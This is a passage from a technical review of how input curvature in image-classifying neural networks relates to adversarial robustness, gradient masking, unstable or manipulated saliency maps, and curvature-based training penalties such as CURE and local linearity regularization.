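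Curvature doesn't stay the same over a step in a network that is almost a ReLU network. The standard network had an average gradient length of 19.7 and an average Hessian norm of 6,062. A quadratic loss with these values could rise by as much as 8.6 over a step of 0.05, including 7.6 from curvature, and a rise of that size would normally change the label. But when Srinivas and colleagues attacked the network with PGD at that radius, it kept the right label on about 77% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. Part of the mismatch probably comes from using averages, since a minority of uncertain pictures can have much longer gradients and larger Hessians than the others. The rest may come from bends that are too short to matter over a step of 0.05.

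Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoid the quadratic assumption. They define γ as the largest error that the linear estimate makes anywhere within the allowed distance. For any allowed change δ, it then follows that

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ

This holds for any differentiable loss and has the same two terms, one for the gradient and one for non-linearity. But γ has no formula, so Qin and colleagues searched for it with 50 steps of PGD, which can miss the true maximum.

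### How both explanations can be right

Robustness depends on both gradient size and curvature, so neither measures it alone. A linear loss with a gradient of length 10 and a margin of 1 has no curvature, yet a step of 0.1 fools it. The most curved case in the table, with ν = 24 and a gradient of length 1, takes a step of at least 0.25. A steep linear function can therefore be easier to fool than a gently sloping curved one, as Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation requires. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' result compares networks with the same gradient and margin, and among those, more upward curvature lowers both bounds.

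The attack results fit this. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a linear estimate was enough to fool it on most images. On most of the others, they had to recompute the gradient during the attack.

The bounds take the gradient, the margin and the curvature as given, so they don't explain why training produces networks with such short fooling distances. Researchers still disagree about why. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect the main cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In small toy networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet-18, a full-sized image network, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition.

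In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of a class varied in only 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every picture, including pictures of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, but it concerns the shape of whole class regions, which the gradient and Hessian at one picture cannot measure.

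### Gradient masking

A network can look more robust than it is if it has short gradients at the data points and high curvature around them. In the example with ν = 24, suppose the gradient shrinks from 1 to 0.1. A linear estimate, which ignores curvature, then puts the fooling distance at 10 instead of 1, but the quadratic lower bound rises only 14%, from 0.25 to 0.28. Both Srinivas et al. and Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. warn against judging robustness by gradient size alone.

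Masked gradients are not always short. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied adversarial training with a one-step attack. A network can lower its loss on one-step adversarial examples either by becoming robust or by making its loss curve sharply near each training picture. In the second case, the gradient at the picture points in a direction that is useless to the attacker, so the attack produces harmless changes. The paper found this sharp curvature in Inception v3, an ImageNet network, after one-step adversarial training. The network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the standard version.

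Several measurements showed that these gradients gave the attack a poor direction. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss of a many-step attack on the standard network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also lowered the cosine of the angle between the one-step and many-step changes from 0.13 to 0.02. The clearest evidence was that one-step changes computed on a different network, Inception v4, caused 36.3% errors in the adversarially trained network, while changes computed from its own gradients caused 26.6%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one using another network's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues got around the masking by first taking a small random step, to leave the sharply curved region, and then computing the gradient at the new point.

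Qin and colleagues measured how much the loss bends in CIFAR-10 networks, using changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. When adversarial training used only one or two PGD steps, the linear estimate of the loss was wrong by up to about 10. With four or more steps, the largest error was around 0.1. Networks trained against weak attacks can thus learn to defeat them by making the loss very non-linear, without becoming robust, and training with stronger attacks prevents this.

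Even adversarial training with many attack steps can lead to overestimated robust accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) compares runs of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, under identical settings. Runs with overestimated robust accuracy tended to have jagged loss surfaces, while normal runs had smooth ones. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes several ways to measure the degree of gradient masking, since a network's gradients can be less useful to an attacker without being worthless.

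### Is low curvature necessary for robustness?

Srinivas and colleagues go further and claim that low curvature is "necessary" for robustness to ℓ2 attacks. They base this on a bound for the change in the loss f over a step δ of length r:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ r‖∇f(x)‖ · (1 + ½ r C_max exp(r C_max))

C_max is the largest normalized curvature within the distance r. (Their main text leaves out the ½, which would move the crossover from 2/C to 1/C, but the proof in their appendix includes it.)

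This is an upper limit on the change in the loss. A small gradient and low curvature are together *sufficient* for robustness, because they keep the limit small, so the loss cannot rise much. If the curvature is high, the limit is large, but the actual change may still be small. The limit therefore does not support their conclusion that, of two networks with equally small gradients, the one with lower curvature will be more robust. The network with the higher limit could still be the more robust one.

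The limit is also very loose. For a step of 0.1, using the least curved network's average C of 25, it is about 17 times the change that the gradient alone could cause. With the standard network's average of 271, it is about 8 trillion times that change. The true limits are probably even higher, because they depend on C_max, which is at least as large as a typical value of C.

A simple function shows that a network can be highly curved and robust. Let the input be a single number x, let the two classes sit at x = −1 and x = 1, and classify by the sign of

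F(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

The second term is a rapid ripple that changes F by at most 0.01, so F has the right sign whenever x is more than 0.01 from zero. An attacker who starts at x = 1 must move at least 0.99 to change the label, compared with 1 if there were no ripple. But the second derivative of F reaches 10,000. At x = 1, the slope is 6.6 and the normalized curvature is about 1,250. A quadratic approximation at that point predicts that a step of 0.015 will change the label, but the true distance is more than 60 times larger. Making the ripple smaller and faster can raise the curvature without limit while bringing the distance needed to change the label closer to 1.

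The prediction fails because the ripple reverses its bend every 0.003 units, a much shorter distance than the attacker needs to move. Measuring the change in slope between two points half a unit apart gives a curvature of at most 40 instead of 10,000.

The direction of bending also matters, because downward curvature protects the network. If the loss starts with a slope of 1 along the gradient and its second derivative in that direction is −24, a step in that direction raises the loss by at most about 0.02 before it starts to fall. The spectral norm ignores signs, so it is also large when the loss bends sharply downwards.

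A weaker version of the necessity claim holds. If the loss is quadratic, a step of length √(2c/ν) along u always fools the network, however small the gradient is. So the network can withstand every change up to a radius R only if the curvature ν is below 2c/R². For R = 0.5 and c = 0.69, the largest possible margin with two classes, ν must be below 5.5. Low curvature is therefore necessary only where the loss would otherwise bend upwards across the whole attack radius.

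A robust network still needs some curvature. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a linear model cannot be constant around its training points and also give different outputs to different points. A deep network can do both, but only if it curves somewhere between those points. Ideally, it would be flat near the training images and curve far from them.

### Flat regions with the wrong label

Low curvature at an input is not evidence that the network's answer there is right. The best evidence for this comes from two studies of curvature with respect to the *weights* rather than the input. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) followed PGD attacks on four kinds of CIFAR-10 network and measured, at each step, how sharply the loss curves with respect to the weights of the layer that turns the network's final features into logits. Sharpness rose until around the third of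 ten steps, then fell to almost zero while the loss kept climbing. The attacks ended in a flat region where the network gave the wrong label, which the paper calls an uncanny valley. Adversarial training moved these valleys further from the original images, but stronger attacks could still reach them. In language models, the available attacks rarely reached such valleys.

The formula for their measure shows why this happens:

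κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j)

Here w stands for the layer's weights, φ for the features that enter it, and p_j for the probability of class j. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability and about 0.02 when it gives one class 99%, whether or not that class is correct. The network switches labels at the ridge and is confident again in the valley.

Curvature in the input should behave similarly, though this comes from a calculation, not a measurement. In a two-class network with locally linear logits, the normalized curvature of the loss is p‖∇m‖, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class and m is that class's logit minus the other class's. For a given slope of m, the curvature is highest when the network is confidently right and close to zero when it is confidently wrong.

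Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, proved what flatness in the weights can guarantee. A change to the input changes the features φ. The next layer multiplies φ by w, so a change to the weights could have had the same effect on the logits. If the loss is flat with respect to w, a small change to the input therefore cannot raise it much. For a network at a minimum of the loss and a change of length δ, they obtain

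rise in loss ≤ (L²κ / 2ρ²) · δ² + (kmL⁶ / 24ρ³) · δ³

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network that computes the features, ρ is a lower limit on the features' length, k is the number of classes and m the number of features.

Making the network flatter shrinks only the δ² term. The δ³ term remains even when κ is zero, which limits how large the guaranteed radius can get. With ten classes, 512 features and L = ρ = 1, the loss of a perfectly flat network is guaranteed to rise by no more than 0.69 only within a radius of 0.15. If L is 10, the radius is 0.0015. Walter and colleagues do not intend the bound as a practical guarantee, but it shows that flatness in the weights gives only local robustness, and little of it when the network is steep. They also show that a network can stay robust beyond the immediate neighbourhood only if its loss curves sharply away from the data.

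Their experiments show that flatness in the weights can change without affecting how easily a network is fooled. They varied flatness without retraining by multiplying w by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the networks more confident and therefore flatter. At a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant along an attack, then rose suddenly. But multiplying w scales all the logits equally and doesn't move the decision boundary, so the same changes to a picture fool the network at every factor.

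## Why does high curvature make input gradients unstable?

The argument for using input gradients as explanations comes from linear models. The gradient of a linear score w·x is the weight vector w, which shows exactly how much each pixel counts and is the same for every picture. For a deep network, the gradient gives the weights of the linear function that best approximates the network near one picture. Curvature determines how far from that picture those weights still apply.

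To make a saliency map, researchers usually take the gradient of the predicted class's logit, add up the absolute values across each pixel's three colour channels, and divide by the total so that the map sums to one. Some methods process the gradient further. Integrated gradients, for instance, averages it along a straight line from a reference image, such as an all-black one, to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

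### Maps that change while the label stays

Ghorbani and colleagues tested saliency maps on 512 ImageNet pictures that SqueezeNet, a small image network, had classified correctly. They moved every pixel value up or down at random by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This held for simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

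Deliberate changes of the same size altered the map far more. The attacks took 300 small steps, each chosen to change the map as much as possible, and kept only pictures whose label had not changed. In one picture of a trailer truck, the attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the Hessian of the class score S. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about ∇²S·δ, which is zero for a linear model. In their example of a single unit g(w·x) under the attack ε·sign(w), the relative change in each pixel's importance is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels.

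In that single-unit illustration, the gradient always points along w, and only its length can change. Every pixel in the map therefore changes by the same factor, which cancels when the map is rescaled to sum to one. For the pattern of a map to change, the network has to combine units with different weight vectors, so that moving the input changes how much each vector contributes to the gradient. In a ReLU network, this happens whenever a unit switches on or off.

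For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the score fastest. The two directions can be at right angles, so an attacker can change the map without changing the prediction.

### Forcing a map of the attacker's choice

In their 2019 experiment, Dombrowski and colleagues searched for a manipulated picture x′ that minimizes

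‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

x is the original picture, h the saliency map and g the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets their relative weight. The search used gradient descent on the pixel values and clipped the values after each step to keep the picture valid.

A ReLU network's gradient map has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the researchers ran the search on the softplus copy described earlier, usually raising β from 10 to 100 as the search progressed.

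They did this for 100 pictures with each of six explanation methods, on a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. For each run, they picked two test pictures at random and altered one so that its explanation map would match the other's. Three of the methods compute their maps from gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and integrated gradients. The other three (guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution) pass scores back through the layers using modified rules. For all six methods, the maps closely resembled their targets and the predicted class did not change. Three other architectures gave comparable results. In one demonstration, the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

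### Surfaces of constant output

The original and manipulated pictures produce almost the same output, so they lie on almost the same surface of constant output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. If the gradient's direction changes a lot over a short move along the surface, the surface must bend sharply in between.

Dombrowski and colleagues made this precise for softplus networks. Let n be the gradient divided by its own length. For two points p and q on the same surface, close enough together,

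‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

where d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface and λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood. The constant C depends on the weights and on how short the gradient gets nearby.

The first inequality holds because the vector n turns at a rate of at most |λ_max| per unit of distance, so its total change is at most |λ_max| times the length of the path. On a circle of radius 0.1, for example, the curvature is 10. Moving 0.1 along the circle turns n by one radian, or 57°, and changes it by 0.96, just under the limit of 1. The second inequality holds because a principal curvature is a Hessian term divided by the gradient length, and the Hessian of a softplus network is at most β times a number fixed by the weights.

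For a ReLU network, β is infinite, so the second limit is infinite too. Nearly identical images may also be far apart when distance is measured along a folded surface, because the path along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between them.

Like the robustness bounds, this is an upper limit, so it proves that low curvature keeps a map stable but not that high curvature makes it unstable. But high curvature does make gradients unstable over short enough steps, because the Hessian's spectral norm is the rate at which the gradient changes in the direction where it changes fastest. Curvature is therefore more closely linked to unstable gradients than to adversarial examples. For example, the function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is highly curved, yet small perturbations barely change its output. Its slope, however, swings from 11 to −9 over about 0.003 units, so an explanation based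 on that slope would depend on which side of a ripple the input fell on.

### Smoothing the explanation

The factor β in the theorem led Dombrowski and colleagues to a defence they call β-smoothing. The ReLU network still makes the prediction, but the map comes from a copy that has the same weights and uses softplus instead of ReLU. A β of around 1 worked well. When a unit's input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 1 only rises from 0.48 to 0.52.

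An older method, SmoothGrad, has a similar effect. It adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the resulting gradients. ReLU's slope is a step from 0 to 1, so its average over noisy inputs is the probability that a noisy input lands above the kink. That probability equals the slope of softplus if the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal one, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the connection only for a one-layer network, but they found that the two methods give similar-looking maps in deep networks. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while β-smoothing needs one.

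Lowering β recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures for all six methods. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but those attacks ended up further from their targets. However, the smoothed map describes the smoothed copy of the network rather than the network that made the prediction.

### How much can the gradient change over a given distance?

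The surface theorem covers only the gradient's direction at points with equal output. Srinivas and colleagues bound the change in the whole gradient, relative to its original length, for a step in any direction. Let f be the loss, v a direction of length 1, s the distance travelled, and C_max the largest normalized curvature along the way, with the small constant ε omitted.

As noted earlier, the gradient can grow by a factor of at most exp(C_max·s) over a distance s. This follows from the chain rule, since the logarithm of its length changes along the path at the rate

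d/ds log‖∇f‖ = ∇f·(∇²f v) / ‖∇f‖² ≤ ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖ ≤ C_max

The published proof then makes one error, which is to set the change in the gradient equal to the Hessian at a single intermediate point multiplied by the input step. The mean value theorem guarantees such a point for a function with one output, but a gradient has many components, and each may need a different point. For example, if f = exp(x₁)·cos(x₂), increasing x₂ by 2π leaves the gradient unchanged. But the Hessian of f multiplies the length of every vector by exp(x₁), which is never zero, so it can't map the input step to zero at any point.

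Adding up the changes along the path avoids the problem. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, took this route to a bound based on the plain Hessian norm. For a step of length r,

∇f(x + rv) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀ʳ ∇²f(x + sv) v ds

The vector inside the integral is no longer than C_max·‖∇f(x + sv)‖, which is at most C_max·‖∇f(x)‖·exp(C_max·s). Integrating this from 0 to r and dividing by the original gradient length gives

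‖∇f(x + rv) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ exp(C_max·r) − 1

The bound in Srinivas and colleagues is C_max·r·exp(C_max·r). This is never smaller than exp(C_max·r) − 1, so their result is true despite the faulty step in the proof. When r is small, both bounds are close to C_max·r. No bound based on C_max alone can be tighter than exp(C_max·r) − 1, because the function exp(C_max·x) has a normalized curvature of C_max everywhere and reaches that bound exactly.

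However, the gradient of exp(Cx) changes only in length, and rescaling a map removes such changes. Changes in direction have a lower limit. The same calculation shows that the unit vector n turns at a rate of at most C_max, so over a distance r the gradient turns by at most C_max·r radians, whether or not the output changes. The table applies both limits to two of the CIFAR-100 networks of Srinivas and colleagues, the standard one (average normalized curvature 271) and the least curved one (25).

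| Distance r | Largest relative change, C = 271 | Largest turn, C = 271 | Largest relative change, C = 25 | Largest turn, C = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.31 | 16° | 0.025 | 1.4° |
| 0.01 | 14 | 155° | 0.28 | 14° |
| 0.1 | 600 billion | no limit | 11 | 143° |

These figures use an average in place of a maximum, so the true limits are higher. Even so, at a distance of 0.01, the limit for the standard network allows the gradient to reverse almost completely.

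### What happens under noise

Srinivas and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random noise with lengths from 0.001 to 0.1 to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. They report that gradients were about ten times as stable in low-curvature networks trained with a gradient-norm penalty as in standard networks. The trend followed the short-step limit, C·r. The size of the gain also fits this limit, since the curvature of the standard networks (271) was about 11 times that of the penalized low-curvature networks (25).

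Random noise is a mild test of gradient stability because it rarely points in the worst direction. If only one of the Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues were nonzero, a typical random step would change the gradient by about 1/55 as much as the worst step of the same length. A tenfold gain in stability under noise may therefore be larger or smaller under an adversarial attack.

The 2020 experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues used much stronger noise, with a standard deviation of up to 2.5% of the pixel range. On a CIFAR-10 picture with values from 0 to 1, that is an ℓ2 length of about 1.4. At this level, the correlation between the gradient maps before and after the noise was added averaged 0.32 in an ordinary ReLU network and 0.73 in a network trained with softplus, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a penalty on the input Hessian. The same training raised the correlation from 0.53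 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation. In the ordinary network, the similarity of the maps fell much faster than accuracy as the noise grew, so the explanations would fail well before the labels did.

### Learning rates, attention maps and adversarial training

In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues used the link they drew between learning rate and input curvature to stabilize gradient maps. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Larger learning rates made the maps more robust, with competitive accuracy and almost no extra computation. Penalizing curvature directly gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long.

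The benefit often did not extend to attention maps. A transformer cuts a picture into patches, and each attention layer assigns weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. People also read these weights as explanations. Softmax makes the weights sum to one, so their stability depends on how concentrated they can become. If a layer can put nearly all its weight on one patch, an attacker may be able to move that weight to another patch, but an attacker can change little if the layer must spread its weight evenly. Larger learning rates allow more concentrated attention, so they can make these maps less stable. Replacing softmax with attention that does not normalize the weights restored the benefit. Input curvature therefore explains unstable gradients, but it does not explain every unstable explanation method.

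Whether adversarial training makes gradients more stable also depends on how stability is measured. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser and steadier under noise, but worsened the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits, where lower is better. For plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the ratio rose from 11.0 to 13.1. Blurring the features in an early layer during adversarial training brought it down to 11.8. Part of the rise may come from the denominator, because adversarial training also tends to make the logits change less. The paper's theory links stability to curvature in a one-layer model. In that model, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' single unit, the plain gradient can change in length but not in pattern.

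### A stable map can still mislead

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) argues that an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant nearby. Ghorbani and colleagues qualify this by noting that when two pictures get conflicting maps, each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own picture. The maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two pictures, and a method that produced the same map for both would hide this.

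*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it describes what the model actually does. Faithfulness is separate from stability, since a method that returned the same map for every picture would be perfectly stable but give no information about the model.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a misleading gradient in a model with zero curvature. A bank scores loan applicants with 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 × income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. The extra term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look irrelevant.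 Because the score is linear, its curvature is zero and its gradient is the same for every applicant, so lowering curvature could not have prevented this.

The gradient is still mathematically correct, but it describes what would happen if income changed and taxes did not, which never occurs in the data. Anders and colleagues proved that the same manipulation is possible whenever the data fill only a few of the available dimensions. In that case, another classifier exists that agrees with the original on all the data and has almost any chosen gradient. They trained such networks on three image datasets, using the number 42 as the target for the gradient map, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

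The proposed remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data. In the loan example, this gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both versions of the score, so gender dominates again. Applying the remedy to images requires first estimating which directions point along the data, which took about 48 hours on four graphics cards for CIFAR-10.

Ordinary training can produce misleading gradient directions even when nobody intends to deceive. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) measured what fraction of the gradient's length lies along the data. On generated digits that vary in 10 of 1,024 dimensions, the fraction was 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. The paper also constructed a classification problem in which a network makes no test errors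 although nearly half its gradients are perpendicular to the data. Gradients that point along the data are not necessarily faithful to the network, since a random vector chosen from those directions also makes a structured, plausible-looking map.

"Stability" has at least two other meanings in this literature, and low input curvature guarantees neither. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses it for agreement between retrained models. When two inputs carry the same information, as income and taxes do, one trained model may rely more on the first and another more on the second. No complete ranking of the inputs can then be both the same for all models and faithful to each. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is a set of features, and it is stable if the prediction stays the same when more features are added to the set.

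Faithfulness is also harder to measure than stability. One common test removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. Another keeps only those features and measures how closely the prediction matches the original. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted measures like these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

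## Does adversarial training work by lowering curvature?

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on altered pictures, and its objective has no term for curvature. Even so, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2018 that it sharply lowers the curvature of the loss, and they argued that this is the main reason it makes networks robust.

### Before and after adversarial fine-tuning

They fine-tuned normally trained ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Starting from trained networks helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

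The researchers then used finite differences to estimate all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian of the loss at each of 100 random test pictures. The original networks had a few very large eigenvalues. After fine-tuning, the largest eigenvalues were far smaller on both datasets, and the decision boundaries were flatter and further from the pictures. The most curved direction also moved closer to the gradient, with the average cosine rising from 0.43 to 0.90.

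Fine-tuning also removed most of the benefit of attacking in many steps. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value.

| Attack | Original network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Increasing the attack from one step to twenty lowered the original network's accuracy by 37.8 percentage points, but the fine-tuned network's by only 4.1. Low curvature explains the difference. FGSM uses the signs of the gradient at the original picture. If the gradient is the same everywhere within the allowed distance, PGD uses the same signs at every step and ends at the same altered picture as FGSM. Extra steps can strengthen the attack only if some signs change along the way, which requires curvature.

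Similar results from a weak attack and a stronger one do not reliably indicate low curvature, because misleading gradients can make both attacks fail. The experiment also does not show whether low curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it.

### Lowering curvature without adversarial examples

To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lowered the curvature directly, with a penalty called CURE (short for curvature regularization). They began with the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is large if the loss bends strongly in any direction, upwards or downwards. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian H, so random vectors z and finite differences give an estimate of it, as described earlier:

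Σ λᵢ² = average of ‖Hz‖² ≈ (1/h²) · average of ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Random directions are an inefficient choice here. Only a few eigenvalues are large, and a random direction among 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the eigenvectors that matter. The gradient lies much closer to the most curved direction, so a single direction based on the gradient captures much more of the curvature. The researchers used the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, because they planned to test with ℓ∞ attacks. (The gradient itself worked almost equally well.) The network then minimizes

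L(x) + α‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², with z = sign(∇L(x)) / ‖sign(∇L(x))‖

where α sets the strength of the penalty and absorbs the factor 1/h². The shifted picture x + hz lies in the same direction as an FGSM example. But CURE doesn't train the network to classify that picture correctly. It only requires the gradient there to be similar to the gradient at x.

They fine-tuned ordinary networks with this objective for 20 epochs, with α = 4 for ResNet-18 and α = 8 for WideResNet-28×10. The step length h rose from 0 to 1.5 during the first five epochs. The units in the paper are probably wrong. According to the paper, pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but a step of 1.5 would then change each value by only 0.03, about a 300th of the attack size of 8. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the same step would change each value by about 7/255, close to the attack size of 8/255. That would fit the stated aim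 of measuring curvature over the distances that matter to an attacker.

The results on CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255, were:

| Network and measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
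| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

CURE thus reached 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. On SVHN, with ε = 12/255 and ten attack steps, it raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with the 33% another group had reported for adversarial training. Each CURE update takes two backward passes, while adversarial training with a strong attack takes around ten.

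### Was the robustness real?

A penalty on gradients could produce gradient masking, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried stronger and different attacks on the WideResNet. Raising the number of PGD steps to 40 or 100 lowered its robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also ran SPSA, which uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did, but accuracy under SPSA was higher, at 44.5%.

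In 2020, Croce and Hein tested both CURE networks with AutoAttack and measured robust accuracies of 38.5% for the WideResNet and 33.7% for the ResNet-18, which are 2.9 and 2.6 points below the original figures. An adversarially trained network from Mądry's group lost 3.0 points in the same evaluation, so the original tests had overstated the robustness of CURE and adversarial training by similar amounts.

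Other second-order penalties have done worse, such as SOAR, which penalizes a second-order estimate of the highest loss within the allowed distance. In *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a ResNet-18 trained with SOAR on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 56.1% under PGD but only 19.7% under AutoAttack. The paper prints identical clean and PGD figures for MNIST, so one of its tables may contain a copying error, but it reports that SOAR's designers had found the same weakness. Qian and colleagues suspect that SOAR fits one type of attack too closely.

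### What the remaining gap implies

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested two reasons why CURE falls short of adversarial training: poorly chosen settings, or effects that a second-order analysis misses. Qin and colleagues later retrained both methods on the same wide network, with softplus activations and a different learning-rate schedule. Under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, CURE's accuracy rose from 37.6% for the published model to 45.4%, and adversarial training's rose from 44.5% to 48.8%. The gap shrank from about 7 points to 3.4, so settings probably explain a good part of it.

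Curvature at the pictures themselves probably does not explain the rest, because the eigenvalues after CURE were very similar to those after adversarial fine-tuning. A more likely reason is that CURE compares the gradient at only two points along one line, whereas adversarial training searches the whole allowed region for a high loss and lowers it there, whatever the shape of the loss in between.

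CURE is also a flawed test of what curvature does, because it can make a network less steep as well as less curved. Within a linear piece of a ReLU network, only softmax and the logarithm curve the loss. With two classes, the Hessian norm of the loss is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖², where p is the probability of the correct class and m is its logit minus the other one. At a given p, the only way to lower this norm is to make m less steep, which makes even an exactly linear classifier harder to fool. CURE also penalizes bending of the logits, because its finite step h crosses kinks between pieces, but its success does not show how much of the robustness comes from reducing that bending.

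Mustafa and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects. They penalized differences between logits, which leaves out softmax, and compared a penalty on the gradient alone with a penalty on the gradient plus the spectral norm of the Hessian. On MNIST, the two performed similarly for attacks up to size 4.0, and the version with the Hessian did better for larger ones. The Hessian term also helped on Fashion-MNIST, though adversarial training did better than both penalties for attacks up to size 4.0. Lower curvature therefore seems to improve robustness beyond what a shorter gradient achieves, but the evidence is from preliminary experiments on two small datasets.

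### Penalizing the error of the linear estimate

Qin and colleagues used a different penalty, the local linearity regularizer (LLR). It is based on their measure γ, the largest error of the linear estimate within the allowed distance. If δ* is the change at which this error occurs, the training objective is

L(x) + λγ + μ|δ*·∇L(x)|

where λ and μ are weights. The second term keeps the loss close to linear and the third keeps it from being steep. Like adversarial training, LLR needs a search by PGD at every update, but the search looks for the point where the linear estimate is most wrong instead of the point where the loss is highest.

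A linear loss can be steep and easy to fool, so it may seem that γ alone could not make a network robust. Qin and colleagues showed that the cross-entropy loss links the two properties. The two-class case with locally linear logits shows how. For a change δ, the linear estimate of the change in loss is −(1 − p)δ·∇m. To second order, the error of this estimate is E = ½p(1 − p)(δ·∇m)². Eliminating δ·∇m gives

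|δ·∇L| = √(2E(1 − p)/p)

If p is 0.9 and E is 0.01, the linear change in loss along δ is only 0.047. So a network that is usually right cannot have a steep loss unless the loss is also noticeably curved. The link is weak when the network is confidently wrong, because (1 − p)/p is then large. Qin and colleagues proved a similar inequality for any number of classes, which accounts for the error of the quadratic approximation. In their experiments, the γ term alone was often enough, but the steepness term helped on some datasets, particularly ImageNet.

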